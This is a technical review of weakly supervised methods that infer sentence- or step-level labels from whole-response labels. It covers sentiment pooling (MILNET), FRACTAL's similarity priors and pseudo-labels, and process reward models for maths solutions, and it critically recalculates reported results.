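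The test used SPOT, a new dataset of 100 Yelp reviews and 97 IMDB reviews. Three crowd workers labeled each of the 2,094 sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They also labeled the reviews clause by clause, because a sentence such as "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant" contains two opinions. MILNET was trained on about 270,000 rated reviews from each site, without sentence labels. The table gives macro-F₁ in percent.

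| Method | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 19.0 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| Predicted review rating for every segment | 55.3 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| The same, gated | 56.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| MILNET | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| MILNET, gated | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| Sentiment dictionary with grammar rules | 56.5 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
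| Network trained on SPOT's own labels | 56.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

On whole sentences, MILNET beat even the network trained on sentence labels, though that network had only one or two thousand labeled sentences. On IMDB clauses, both that network and the dictionary beat MILNET.

In the gated rows, a model that gives every sentence the predicted rating of its review, then shrinks the unimportant ones towards neutral, comes within 2.5 points of gated MILNET on three of the four tests. Much of the task was evidently recognising neutral segments, and MILNET still did this poorly, with an F₁ of 44.6% for neutral Yelp sentences. The method also needs a few sentence labels, because Angelidis and Lapata used SPOT to choose the cut-offs between negative, neutral and positive.

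People also judged short summaries made of the most positive and negative segments. With clauses as segments, 61% thought MILNET's summary showed the praise and complaints best, against 28% for the gated review-level model. With whole sentences, the two models hardly differed (37% against 34%). People found MILNET's clause summaries more informative than its sentence summaries, but 70% found the sentence version easier to read. The opening words of the review were almost as informative as MILNET's clauses (34% against 37%, not a significant difference), but much worse at showing praise and complaints.

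### Better sentence vectors or better pooling?

MILNET also beat the method of Kotzias and colleagues on the kind of test they had used, with accuracy of 94.0% against 86.3% on Yelp and 91.9% against 86.0% on IMDB. Most of the improvement came from better sentence vectors. When Angelidis and Lapata gave the older method the vectors MILNET learned, it reached 93.2% on Yelp and 91.0% on IMDB.

Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Opinion Mining and Public Health*, questioned the value of multiple-instance learning more directly. They trained ordinary networks on whole reviews and then gave them single sentences, as if each were a short review. On SPOT, these networks did at least as well as multiple-instance networks with several kinds of pooling.

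Karamanolakis and colleagues then improved the pooling. MILNET computes its attention weights with a softmax, which can give one sentence most of the weight. If two sentences have importance values of 2 and 4, the softmax gives the second 7.4 times the weight of the first. Their network instead passes each value through the function σ, giving 0.88 and 0.98, and divides each result by their sum, so both sentences count almost equally. The change raised F₁ by up to 9.8% over the best earlier models. Weighting sentences more evenly suits reviews because most sentences in a positive or negative review share its sentiment (between 55% and 74% in SPOT).

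Other labels depend on much less of the text. Carbonneau and colleagues note that often only a short passage or a few words reveal a document's class. Karamanolakis and colleagues studied restaurant reviews that New York City epidemiologists had checked for reports of food poisoning. In the reviews with such a report, only a quarter of the sentences were about the food poisoning. Plain averaging fails here because it penalizes correct scores, as it did with the Danube answer. With the new weights, the network found 48.6% more of the relevant cases than earlier models.

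### Finding topics in student essays

In *Multiple Instance Learning for Content Feedback Localization without Annotation* (2020), Hellman, Murray and colleagues worked with content instead of opinion. They wanted to show students where their psychology essays covered each topic required by the marking scheme. They used 1,337 essays on four questions. Two experts had rated each essay's coverage of five to eight topics from 0 (omitted or incorrect) to 2 (complete) and marked the passages about each topic.

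The method copies an essay's topic score to all its sentences. It scores a new sentence by averaging the copied scores of the 400 most similar training sentences, and it gives an essay the score of its highest-scoring sentence. For a typical topic, the experts had marked only 6% to 15% of sentences, so most of the sentences with a high copied score are unrelated to the topic. The method still located the marked passages fairly well. The table compares it with the same technique trained on the marked passages, and with an older method that predicts the essay's score and measures how removing a sentence changes the prediction.

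| Essay question | AUC-ROC, trained on passages | AUC-ROC, copied scores | AUC-ROC, sentence removal | Correlation with essay scores, copied scores | Correlation with essay scores, sentence removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure therapy | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Piaget's stages | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Sensory study | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Sleep stages | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

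The removal method predicted the essay scores about equally well but was much worse at finding the passages, so good predictions for whole texts were again a poor guide to the accuracy of sentence scores. The method was designed for a slightly different purpose, to find sentences that deserve feedback. Taking the best sentence's score predicted the essay scores better than averaging did on all four questions, as expected when a single correct definition can earn full marks.

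The method finds where a student discusses a topic, even if the student gets it wrong. Incorrect answers were uncommon in these essays compared with partial or missing ones. Hellman and colleagues expect detecting misconceptions to matter far more in subjects such as accounting or computer science.

### From opinions to facts

Factual errors in generated text are harder to trace than sentiment. Sometimes only one sentence in ten is false, so any kind of average works only if that sentence gets nearly all the weight. The ratings are also less reliable, because a restaurant reviewer knows whether the meal was disappointing, but someone rating a chatbot's answer about the Danube may not know that the river doesn't flow through Prague.

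Sentiment also usually shows in the words. "The steak was too tough" is a complaint in any review, and food poisoning, though rare, is easy to recognise in a description. But the false sentence "The Danube flows through Prague" looks just like the true sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna". The similarity penalty of Kotzias and colleagues would pull the scores of these two sentences together unless their vectors were already far apart. The text-similarity prior that Makhija and colleagues later used has the same problem.

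The essays are the closest match, because they are about content and one sentence can decide the score. But hundreds of students had answered each question, so every important point appeared many times in slightly different words. Ratings of chatbot answers usually cover many different prompts. A developer could have people rate several hundred answers to one question, but the resulting scorer would probably be of little use for other questions.

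The accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, because a current language model can judge the sentiment of a sentence directly, without learning from star ratings. Newer work also uses language models to prepare the instances. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025), which looks for distorted patterns of thinking in text, uses a language model to produce smaller units of meaning, each with a label and an importance score. For factual errors, the more useful change is that these models have learned from text that mentions Vienna and the Danube together many times, so they may be able to tell the two sentences about the Danube apart before anyone has rated an answer.

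## Can extra information about sentences replace sentence labels?

A language model's estimate that the Prague sentence is false, or a cruder hint such as a sentence's similarity to its source, could help a model trained on response labels identify the sentence responsible. FRACTAL, a method from the paper of the same name by Makhija and colleagues, adds two kinds of hint to the bag loss, then converts the trained model's scores into labels for a second round of training. These hints are called priors because they are rough advance estimates of the labels.

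### Two additions to the loss

A *point prior* pᵢ is a guess between 0 and 1 at the label of a single sentence. The standard guess in FRACTAL is similarity. A text encoder turns the sentence and its source (or the question) into vectors xᵢ and u, and

pᵢ = (1 + cos(xᵢ, u))/2,

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For summaries, Makhija and colleagues also tried an entailment score, which is another model's estimate of how likely the sentence is to follow from the source. The loss compares each prior with the model's own score sᵢ:

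L(point) = average of −pᵢ log sᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ) over all sentences.

This is lowest when sᵢ = pᵢ, so it pulls every score towards its prior, including the scores of sentences that get no gradient from minimum pooling.

A good prior can correct the example in which minimum pooling treated the wrong sentence as the faulty one. The Black Sea sentence had the lowest score in both a faulty and a sound answer and got stuck at 0.5, while the Prague sentence stayed at 0.8. Suppose an entailment model gives the Prague sentence a prior of 0.2 and the Black Sea sentence 0.9, and the loss puts a weight of 0.4 on the priors and 0.6 on the response labels. If both answers have three sentences, the Black Sea sentence settles near 0.57, while the prior pulls the Prague sentence down towards 0.2. Once the Prague sentence has the lowest score in the faulty answer, the bag loss for that answer starts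 lowering it too and stops lowering the Black Sea sentence's score.

A similarity prior would probably fail here because the sentences about Prague and Vienna look almost the same. If the Prague sentence had a prior of 0.9, the point loss would raise its score.

A *pair prior* qᵢⱼ is a guess at the chance that two sentences have the same label. FRACTAL uses (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two sentence vectors. The loss is

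L(pair) = average of |qᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ| × |qᵢⱼ − (1 − sᵢ)(1 − sⱼ)| over all pairs.

Here sᵢsⱼ is the chance that both sentences are sound, and (1 − sᵢ)(1 − sⱼ) is the chance that both are faulty. The average covers every pair in a training batch, so a sentence in one response can affect the score of a similar sentence in another.

Makhija and colleagues designed this loss to be lowest when the two predictions agree with the prior, but it only partly does this. The loss is q(1 − q) if both scores are 0 or both are 1, and q² if one is 0 and the other 1. For two nearly identical sentences with q = 0.95, the loss is 0.05 for equal scores and 0.90 for different ones, so training strongly pushes the model to score them alike. For q = 0, where the labels should differ, the loss is zero either way. Equal scores are penalized more than different ones by at most 0.125, at q = 0.25. The pair prior therefore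 mostly pulls the scores of similar sentences together, including those of the true sentence about Vienna and the false one about Prague.

The complete loss is a weighted average:

L = λ L(bag) + λ₁ L(point) + λ₂ L(pair), with λ + λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

The weights are chosen by a search in steps of 0.1, which can drop an unhelpful prior by setting its weight to zero. Makhija and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the settings on response labels or sentence labels. Using sentence labels means that someone still has to label sentences, while using response labels can favour a model that is worse on sentences, as happened on their search data.

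### From scores to the likeliest labels

After this first round, FRACTAL creates pseudo-labels, which are model-produced labels that later training treats as true. For each response, it looks for the most probable sentence labels that agree with the response's label.

Suppose the model scores the three sentences of the Danube answer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. If the labels are independent, the most likely combination is 1, 1, 1, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. But the rater marked the answer 0, so under the minimum rule at least one sentence must be 0. The most likely combination that meets this condition is 1, 0, 1, at 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.29, followed by 1, 1, 0 at 0.11. FRACTAL therefore picks 1, 0, 1, which is correct.

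The algorithm doesn't need to list all the combinations:

1. If the response is sound, label every sentence 1.
2. If it is faulty, round each score to 0 or 1.
3. If this gives only 1s, change the label of the lowest-scoring sentence to 0.

The last step works because changing a sentence's label from 1 to 0 multiplies the probability by (1 − s)/s, where s is the sentence's score. The factors here are 0.11, 0.67 and 0.25, and the lowest score always gives the largest factor. When grades run from 0 to 4 and a passage's grade is the highest of its sentence grades, a longer version of the method lowers any sentence grade that exceeds the passage's grade. If no sentence then has the passage's grade, the method raises one to that grade, choosing the sentence for which this reduces the probability least.

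A second model then trains on these labels as if people had supplied them, so their uncertainty is lost. Given that the Danube answer is faulty, the chance that the labels 1, 0, 1 are all correct is 0.29/0.57, or 51%. The Black Sea sentence gets a 1 even though the first model's scores imply a 35% chance that it is false. If the first model had instead scored the sentences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the same procedure would have labeled the Black Sea sentence false and the Prague sentence true, and the second model would have learned the mistake. A faulty response whose sentences all score above 0.5 also gets exactly one 0, even if two of its sentences are false.

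Makhija and colleagues believe that nobody had studied such priors for multiple-instance learning or label proportions before. That is too strong. Kotzias and colleagues had already combined review ratings with a penalty on different scores for similar sentences. Havaldar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, a Google paper that shares an author with FRACTAL, combined the number of positives in each bag with a similarity rule to create pseudo-labels for tables and images. They gave a set of labels the probability

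P(y) ∝ exp(−λ_b × (squared errors in the bag counts) − λ_s × (weighted disagreements between neighbours)),

and estimated each item's label with belief propagation, a method in which connected items repeatedly update each other's probabilities.

Havaldar and colleagues' pseudo-labelling step considers all the bags together, unlike FRACTAL's, so a neighbour in another bag can change an item's pseudo-label. FRACTAL's pseudo-labels always agree with the response's label, but Havaldar and colleagues round estimated probabilities, which can produce pseudo-labels that contradict the bag counts. They therefore added a bag loss to the next training step. Most of their improvement came from linking each item to its single nearest neighbour.

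### Six datasets, one with preferences between whole answers

Every FRACTAL model uses the same scorer, made up of the encoder Sentence-T5 Large and a small network with 73,728 parameters. The scorer splits documents longer than 2,000 tokens into parts and averages their vectors with learned weights. It has to compress a whole passage into one vector before the network can compare it with a sentence, so a detail such as the name of a city may be lost.

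Makhija and colleagues compared FRACTAL with the plain bag loss, with a model trained on whole responses and then applied to sentences, and with the same scorer trained on sentence labels ("full supervision"). They also used the similarity and entailment scores directly, without any training. The six datasets differ in where the response labels came from:

| Dataset | Task | Responses and sentences for training | Rule | Source of the response labels |
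|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Feedback | Find irrelevant or repetitive sentences in answers | 14,000 and 93,800 | Average | People's choices between two answers |
| FiRA | Grade sentences by relevance to a search | 18,000 and 102,000 | Maximum | Apparently people's grades for single words |
| MultiSpanQA | Find sentences that contain an answer | 5,000 and 47,000 | Maximum | Marked answers in the text |
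| WikiCatSum | Find unsupported sentences in summaries | 45,000 and 209,000 | Minimum | Artificial errors |
| AquaMuSe | Find unsupported sentences in summaries | 3,000 and 13,500 | Minimum | Artificial errors |
| PRM800K | Find wrong steps in mathematics | 98,000 and 663,000 | Minimum | Correctness of the solution |

In MultiSpanQA, the response labels follow from the sentence labels. No rater judged a whole passage, so none could misapply the maximum rule. According to *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, MultiSpanQA takes its questions and Wikipedia passages from a larger collection, Natural Questions, which annotators searched again for answers spread over several places. Makhija and colleagues labeled a sentence 1 if it overlapped with a marked answer. Since every passage contained an answer, they created negative examples by extracting stretches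 of text that contained none.

The summary datasets work similarly. The original summaries count as sound, so every sentence gets a 1. To make faulty summaries, Makhija and colleagues either had the language model PaLM 2 replace some sentences, or masked some names, numbers and verbs and had a smaller model, BERT, fill the gaps. They labeled the altered sentences 0 and kept the others at 1, so the minimum rule holds exactly.

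These labels are easy to produce but not always right. In one published example, a replacement sentence describes an Indian dancer and politician as an advocate for animal welfare. The summary is recognisably about Rukmini Devi Arundale, who was a well-known campaigner for animals, so the source documents may well support the sentence even though it is labelled faulty. Original summaries can also contain unsupported claims. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an entailment model rated human-written summaries of BBC articles as less clearly supported by the articles than summaries written by one language model. Makhija and colleagues didn't filter out such cases.

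Artificial errors can also differ from the original text in ways unrelated to truth. WikiCatSum is in lower case, with a space before each comma, but a replacement sentence in the published example begins with a capital letter and has no space before its commas. A scorer trained on sentence labels could learn to detect this formatting instead of comparing the sentence with its source, which might partly explain the good result with full supervision.

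People labeled the individual steps in PRM800K, but Makhija and colleagues don't explain whether a solution's label comes from the step labels or from its final answer. That leaves QA-Feedback as the only dataset whose labels clearly come from people who judged whole responses.

### Recalculating the 93%

Makhija and colleagues report that FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of the performance of full supervision with about 10% of the labels. Both figures fit the results on MultiSpanQA, where 5,000 passage labels replace 47,000 sentence labels and FRACTAL's AUC-ROC is 0.687, or 94% of the 0.734 reached with full supervision.

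This ratio flatters FRACTAL because AUC-ROC starts at 0.5 for guessing. A random scorer would reach 0.5/0.734, or 68% of supervised performance, without learning anything. A fairer measure is the share of the improvement over guessing:

(FRACTAL − 0.5)/(full supervision − 0.5).

For MultiSpanQA this is 0.187/0.234, or 80%. The table gives both measures for the five datasets with AUC-ROC results.

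| Dataset | Plain bag loss | FRACTAL | Full supervision | FRACTAL ÷ full supervision | Share of improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 | 94% | 80% |
| QA-Feedback | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 | 82% | 24% |
| WikiCatSum | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 | 77% | 43% |
| AquaMuSe | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 | 93% | 83% |
| PRM800K | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 91% | 61% |

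By the original measure, FRACTAL never falls below 77%. By the corrected one, it ranges from 24% to 83%. (On FiRA, which uses a different measure, FRACTAL's error of 0.293 is about halfway between those of the bag loss and full supervision.)

The scorer also does poorly on two of these datasets with full supervision. On PRM800K, it reaches only 0.652 after training on hundreds of thousands of labeled steps, so 61% of that improvement over guessing gives only 0.593. At 0.593, a random correct step outranks a random wrong one about three times in five.

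FRACTAL's 0.025 lead over the plain bag loss on MultiSpanQA could be due to chance. The standard deviation between runs is over 0.06 for both methods, so with ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.029. On the other four datasets, the lead is at least three standard errors.

The other two measures that Makhija and colleagues report are even easier to misread. On MultiSpanQA, the similarity baseline found none of the sentences that contain an answer, but its accuracy was still 0.851 because only about 15% of the test sentences contain one. That is 98% of the accuracy reached with supervised training. FRACTAL's accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.843, although it ranks the sentences far better.

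The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) has a similar problem. Random guessing gets an AUC-PR roughly equal to the share of positives, which is high when most sentences are sound. On WikiCatSum, FRACTAL reaches 98% of the supervised model's AUC-PR. The similarity baseline reaches 93%, even though its AUC-ROC is only 0.408.

### What the priors contribute

To help separate the effect of the response labels from that of the priors, the next table shows FRACTAL's AUC-ROC on sentences as Makhija and colleagues added each part. The MultiSpanQA figure for both priors comes from the appendix, and the corresponding AquaMuSe figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, so small differences from neighbouring figures mean little.

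| Dataset | Similarity alone | Plain bag loss | With point prior | With pair prior | With both | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 0.455 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.625 | 0.687 |
| QA-Feedback | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.528 | 0.537 | – |
| WikiCatSum | 0.408 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.518 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| AquaMuSe | 0.632 | 0.747 | – | – | 0.789 | 0.815 |
| PRM800K | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.593 |

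The clearest success is on AquaMuSe, where combining similarity with the bag loss does better than similarity alone (0.632) or the bag loss alone (0.747). The way the dataset was built may have helped. *Exploring Neural Models for Query-Focused Summarization* (2021) reports that AquaMuSe's creators chose the source documents by their similarity to the summary. Sentences from the original summary are therefore likely to resemble the sources, an advantage the replacement sentences did not have.

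On MultiSpanQA, the priors contributed little. Similarity to the question by itself ranks sentences worse than guessing, although Makhija and colleagues call it a useful signal for finding answers. Their own example shows why, since a sentence about a working gallows in London has a lot in common with a question about the last people hanged in England but doesn't answer it. The pair prior lowered the result from 0.662 to 0.629, so the claim that priors improve performance on all tasks is wrong for this prior.

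The strangest result is on WikiCatSum, where neither similarity nor the bag loss beats guessing on its own, but combining them gives 0.636. Makhija and colleagues suggest that the priors add insight about individual sentences, but this is unlikely because the priors rank sentences worse than chance. The point loss more probably helps by stabilising training, since it gives every sentence a gradient and keeps scores away from 0 and 1. The researchers could have tested this by giving all sentences the same prior, say 0.8. If the result had stayed near 0.636, the similarities themselves would have been irrelevant.

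The entailment prior is a much better guess at the label. It comes from an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on several datasets to judge whether one text follows from another. Without any response labels, it scores 0.639 on WikiCatSum. Adding it to the bag loss gives 0.643, as does FRACTAL with pseudo-labels, so the 45,000 response labels added 0.004. Response labels helped more on the other two datasets for which Makhija and colleagues report the entailment model's results. FRACTAL used only the cruder similarity priors there, but it beat the entailment model on both AquaMuSe (0.815 against 0.793) and MultiSpanQA (0.687 against 0.631).

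Pseudo-labels clearly improved results only on AquaMuSe, where they raised the AUC-ROC by about 0.025. The increases on MultiSpanQA and PRM800K (0.005 on the latter) were within the variation between runs. On WikiCatSum, pseudo-labels did not improve the best model with a prior. These results are roughly what one would expect, because the algorithm adds only the response label, which was already used to train the first model, and it assigns 0s to the sentences that the first model scored lowest.

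### Pooling functions and the share of sound responses

In two more experiments on WikiCatSum, the benefit of the priors depended on the setting. The choice of pooling function mattered more with the priors than without them. With the priors, the minimum scored 0.643, the generalised mean 0.631 and the product 0.599, the same order as with the plain bag loss. Perhaps the point prior makes the product's main advantage redundant because it already gives every sentence a gradient.

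The other experiment varied the share of sound summaries in the training set. Every row uses the similarity prior, and the 50% row also uses the pair prior.

| Sound responses | Plain bag loss | With priors | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| 40% | 0.569 | 0.618 | 0.759 |
| 50% | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.831 |
| 60% | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.784 |
| 70% | 0.563 | 0.626 | 0.721 |

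The main results use the 50% row, where the plain bag loss does worst by a wide margin. The priors improve the AUC-ROC by 0.161 in that row, but by an average of only 0.035 in the other four. FRACTAL's improvement over the bag loss is by far the largest on WikiCatSum, so this one row strongly influences how good the method looks.

Scores with the bag loss show no steady improvement as the share of sound responses grows. A larger share might have made training easier, at least until faulty responses became too rare, because sound responses provide more information. The score drops by 0.09 between 40% and 50% and rises by 0.14 between 50% and 60%, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of the shares. The models with priors score between 0.618 and 0.639 at every share and recover 42% to 57% of the supervised improvement over guessing, so the modest result on WikiCatSum isn't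 just an artefact of the 50% row.

### Why human preferences gave the weakest result

FRACTAL did worst on QA-Feedback, the dataset closest to how developers collect ratings. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They had a small language model write four answers to each question, using passages from Wikipedia. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test compared the answers in pairs and separately marked the errors in one answer per question.

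One problem is that the workers based their preferences on all the errors they could find, including false claims and missing information, while Makhija and colleagues tested only whether the model could find irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent sentences. The workers marked 75% of the answers as incomplete, and missing information isn't in any sentence that could be given a low score.

Relevance and completeness can conflict. When Wu and colleagues trained a language model with more emphasis on relevance, its answers became shorter, less complete and less factual. Suppose one answer about the Danube names Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade but digresses into the history of steamships, while another stays on topic but names no cities. If a worker prefers the first answer, training raises the scores of all its sentences, including the one about steamships.

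The preferences are also hard to predict. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on them chose the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models of Makhija and colleagues did about as well, reaching 55% with the plain bag loss and 57% with the point prior. If a model can barely predict which answer people prefer, its predictions provide little information for scoring individual sentences.

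Judging relevance is difficult even with direct labels. Two workers agreed on 83% of the parts of sentences they both judged, and Wu and colleagues' relevance model judged 69.6% of them correctly. All 20 of the model's mistakes that Wu and colleagues checked concerned background information that one reader might welcome and another find unnecessary. This limits what any scorer can achieve on the test, but it doesn't explain why FRACTAL falls so far short of full supervision.

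FRACTAL may have learned almost nothing from the preferences. The best setting weighted the preferences at 0.3, the point prior at 0.2 and the pair prior at 0.5, and reached an AUC-ROC of 0.537. Similarity to the Wikipedia passages reaches 0.535 without any training.

The saving in labels is doubtful here too. Makhija and colleagues count 93,800 training sentences, but the workers marked errors in only one answer per question, which gave Wu and colleagues 15,438 labeled parts of sentences for training. If full supervision used only these human labels, it needed about as many labels as there were preferences (14,000) and learned much more from them. When Makhija and colleagues added labels for a fifth of the sentences to the preferences, the AUC-ROC rose to 0.585.

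## Can wrong reasoning steps be found from whole-solution labels?

Labels for whole responses are easiest to get in mathematics. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the last line of a solution against it, without human ratings. Using labels on whole solutions, FRACTAL reached an AUC-ROC of only 0.593 on PRM800K, but its scorer was small and processed each step separately. Newer methods train an entire language model that reads the solution from the beginning.

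Jia and colleagues give an example that shows the task. Six German, five French and three Italian delegates sit in a row of 14 chairs, and each country's delegates want to sit together. A solution counts the possible arrangements, here in shortened form:

> 1. The three groups can stand in 3! = 6 orders.
> 2. Within the groups there are 6! = 720, 5! = 120 and 3! = 6 orders.
> 3. The total is 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 = 6 × 518,400 = 3,104,400.
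> 4. The answer is 3,104,400.

The product should be 3,110,400, so the solution gets a 0. A good process reward model would point to step 3.

*ProcessBench* (2024) introduced a test, also called ProcessBench, in which a model reads a problem and a solution, then names only the earliest faulty step or says that every step is correct. Faults include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. The test has about 3,400 solutions in four parts, from the school problems of GSM8K through MATH to the much harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

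The score combines the share a of faulty solutions in which the model names the right step and the share b of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

This differs from the F₁ in earlier comparisons, which combined precision and recall. A model that passes every solution scores 0, and one that finds 20% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores 33%.

### Finishing the solution many times

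The most common way to label steps without human annotators is to cut a solution off after a step and see whether a language model can still reach the right answer from there. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write eight endings, or rollouts, after every step. The soft label of a step is the share of endings that reach the known answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one ending does. The paper labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on the hard labels.

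A score learned from rollouts is the probability that the prefix leads to a correct final answer, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) says of its own version. This is different from whether a step is correct. After the wrong step 3 of the delegates problem, a completer might redo the multiplication. If it does so in 10% of endings, there is a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance that at least one of eight endings is right and the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. On difficult problems, a correct step can get a 0. If the completer succeeds from that step in only 20% of endings, there is a 0.8⁸ = 17% chance that all eight fail.

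*Athena* (2025) found that step labels were 78.2% accurate when a weak model completed the solutions and 83.4% accurate when a strong model did. Labels on which the two models agreed were 94.1% accurate, probably because the models make different mistakes. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, while a weak one can fail even after a correct step. *SPARE* (2025) estimates that rollout labels on GSM8K are 85% to 87% accurate, based partly on a very small manual check. Even at 85%, if mistakes are independent, only about one in five ten-step solutions has all its labels right. These errors do a lot of damage, since correcting such labels during training raised the average F1 by up to 27 points in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

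Rollouts also take a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 endings, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting step labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) avoids most of the rollouts by using binary search to find the error. It first generates endings from the middle of the solution. If any ending succeeds, it searches the second half, and otherwise it searches the first. A sixteen-step solution then takes four rounds instead of sixteen. But the search assumes that completers never recover from an error and never fail after a correct prefix, so a single ending that recovers from an error sends it into the wrong half.

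### A reward divided among the steps

Yuan and colleagues avoid rollouts altogether. They compute a solution's reward from two language models, the one in training and a fixed reference model:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained writes the solution y, π_ref(y) is that probability for the reference model, and β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely. A cross-entropy loss compares σ(r) with the label of the whole solution. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each step's reward is the part of the sum from its own tokens.

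A step's score is therefore its share of a total, and the loss depends only on the total, as it did with differences between running scores. If the delegates solution has a reward of −2, shares of 0.1, 0.1, −2.1 and −0.1 would identify the third step as wrong, but four equal shares of −0.5 would give the same loss. The gradient of the loss is also the same for every share.

Yuan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust the shares anyway. Let qₜ be the sum of the shares up to step t. They prove that

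qₜ = β log(average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's possible endings),

so a prefix scores highly if it has highly rewarded endings. The proof is short, because e^(r/β) is just the ratio of the two probabilities, and the part of that ratio that belongs to the endings averages to 1. But this argument works for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the scores of prefixes agree with the model's own scores for complete solutions, which may themselves be wrong.

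The paper also shows that qₜ lies between the average and maximum rewards of the endings, and suggests that this makes it more accurate than soft or hard rollout labels. But at β = 0.05, the value used in its experiments, qₜ can be very close to the maximum. Suppose good endings have a reward of 0 and bad ones −1. If only 1% of endings are good, the average is −0.99, but qₜ ≈ 0.05 × log 0.01 ≈ −0.23. As with hard labels, a prefix that almost always ends badly can therefore score closer to success than to failure.

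Yuan and colleagues mainly tested their model by having it choose among complete solutions. It did better than their version of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training didn't improve it further. Testing the model on complete solutions can't show whether the individual shares are right.

### Scoring prefixes for errors so far

Jia and colleagues want a score that depends only on whether an error has occurred. Their method, LCA (for "learnable credit assignment"), treats a solution as a bag and its prefixes as the instances. A prefix is faulty if it contains any error, so the labels for the delegates problem are 1, 1, 0, 0. After training, the model put the chance of an error in the four prefixes at 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. (This is one of two examples that they chose to print, so it shows what success looks like, not how common it is.)

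Errors never disappear under this definition, so the last prefix alone determines the solution's label. This is why maximum pooling collapsed into scoring only the final step. LCA replaces the maximum with the softmax-weighted sum, in which every prefix keeps some weight. The next table shows the resulting losses for a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 3, with three sets of error scores at the three temperatures that Jia and colleagues used in different experiments.

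| Temperature α | Only the last prefix flagged | Correct scores | Every prefix flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.46 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| 0.03 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | 0 |

As in the shorter Danube example, only sound solutions discourage flagging every prefix. The incentive to flag errors before the last prefix is strong at a temperature of 1 and almost gone at 0.03. If LCA avoids the collapse at 0.03, it is probably because all prefixes start training with similar scores and therefore similar weights, so the model can learn from the early ones before the last one dominates.

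### What the consistency theorem covers

Jia and colleagues prove that, at a sufficiently low temperature, the true prefix labels give the lowest expected loss. Any other scores that do as well differ from these labels only on prefixes with zero probability.

The theorem makes one assumption about the data, which is that any set of sound prefixes turns up in faulty solutions at most M times as often as in sound ones, for some fixed number M. At least one in M + 1 of the solutions that begin with any given sound prefix must therefore be sound, or about 9% when M = 10. The assumption excludes Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, in which harmless instances never appear in a harmless bag. It is hard to satisfy on problems that the language model almost never solves, because even sound prefixes then rarely lead to sound solutions. Learning LCA's score therefore depends on sound prefixes' chances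 of eventual success, even though the score doesn't measure those chances.

The proof holds only below a certain temperature, which depends on M and the length of the solutions. For solutions of up to ten steps, the temperature must be below about 0.10 if M is 10 and below about 0.023 if M is 100. For any M and length, it must be below 0.5. The main experiments used 1.0, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

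A small example shows that this is more than a technicality. Suppose every solution to a problem has two steps. The first is the same correct step in all of them, and the second is wrong in 90% of them. At a temperature of 1, slightly raising the error score of the correct first step lowers the expected loss. Per unit of increase, the faulty solutions reduce the loss by 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, while the sound ones add only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At a temperature of 0.2, the correct scores once again give the lowest expected loss.

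The theorem also describes only where the loss is lowest, and Jia and colleagues point out that training may not get there. Their training doesn't follow the exact gradient of the loss, because it treats the softmax weights as constants to keep early wrong guesses from reinforcing themselves. With a temperature of 0.2, treating the weights this way raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 62.5 to 64.3, and scores improved on all four parts of the benchmark.

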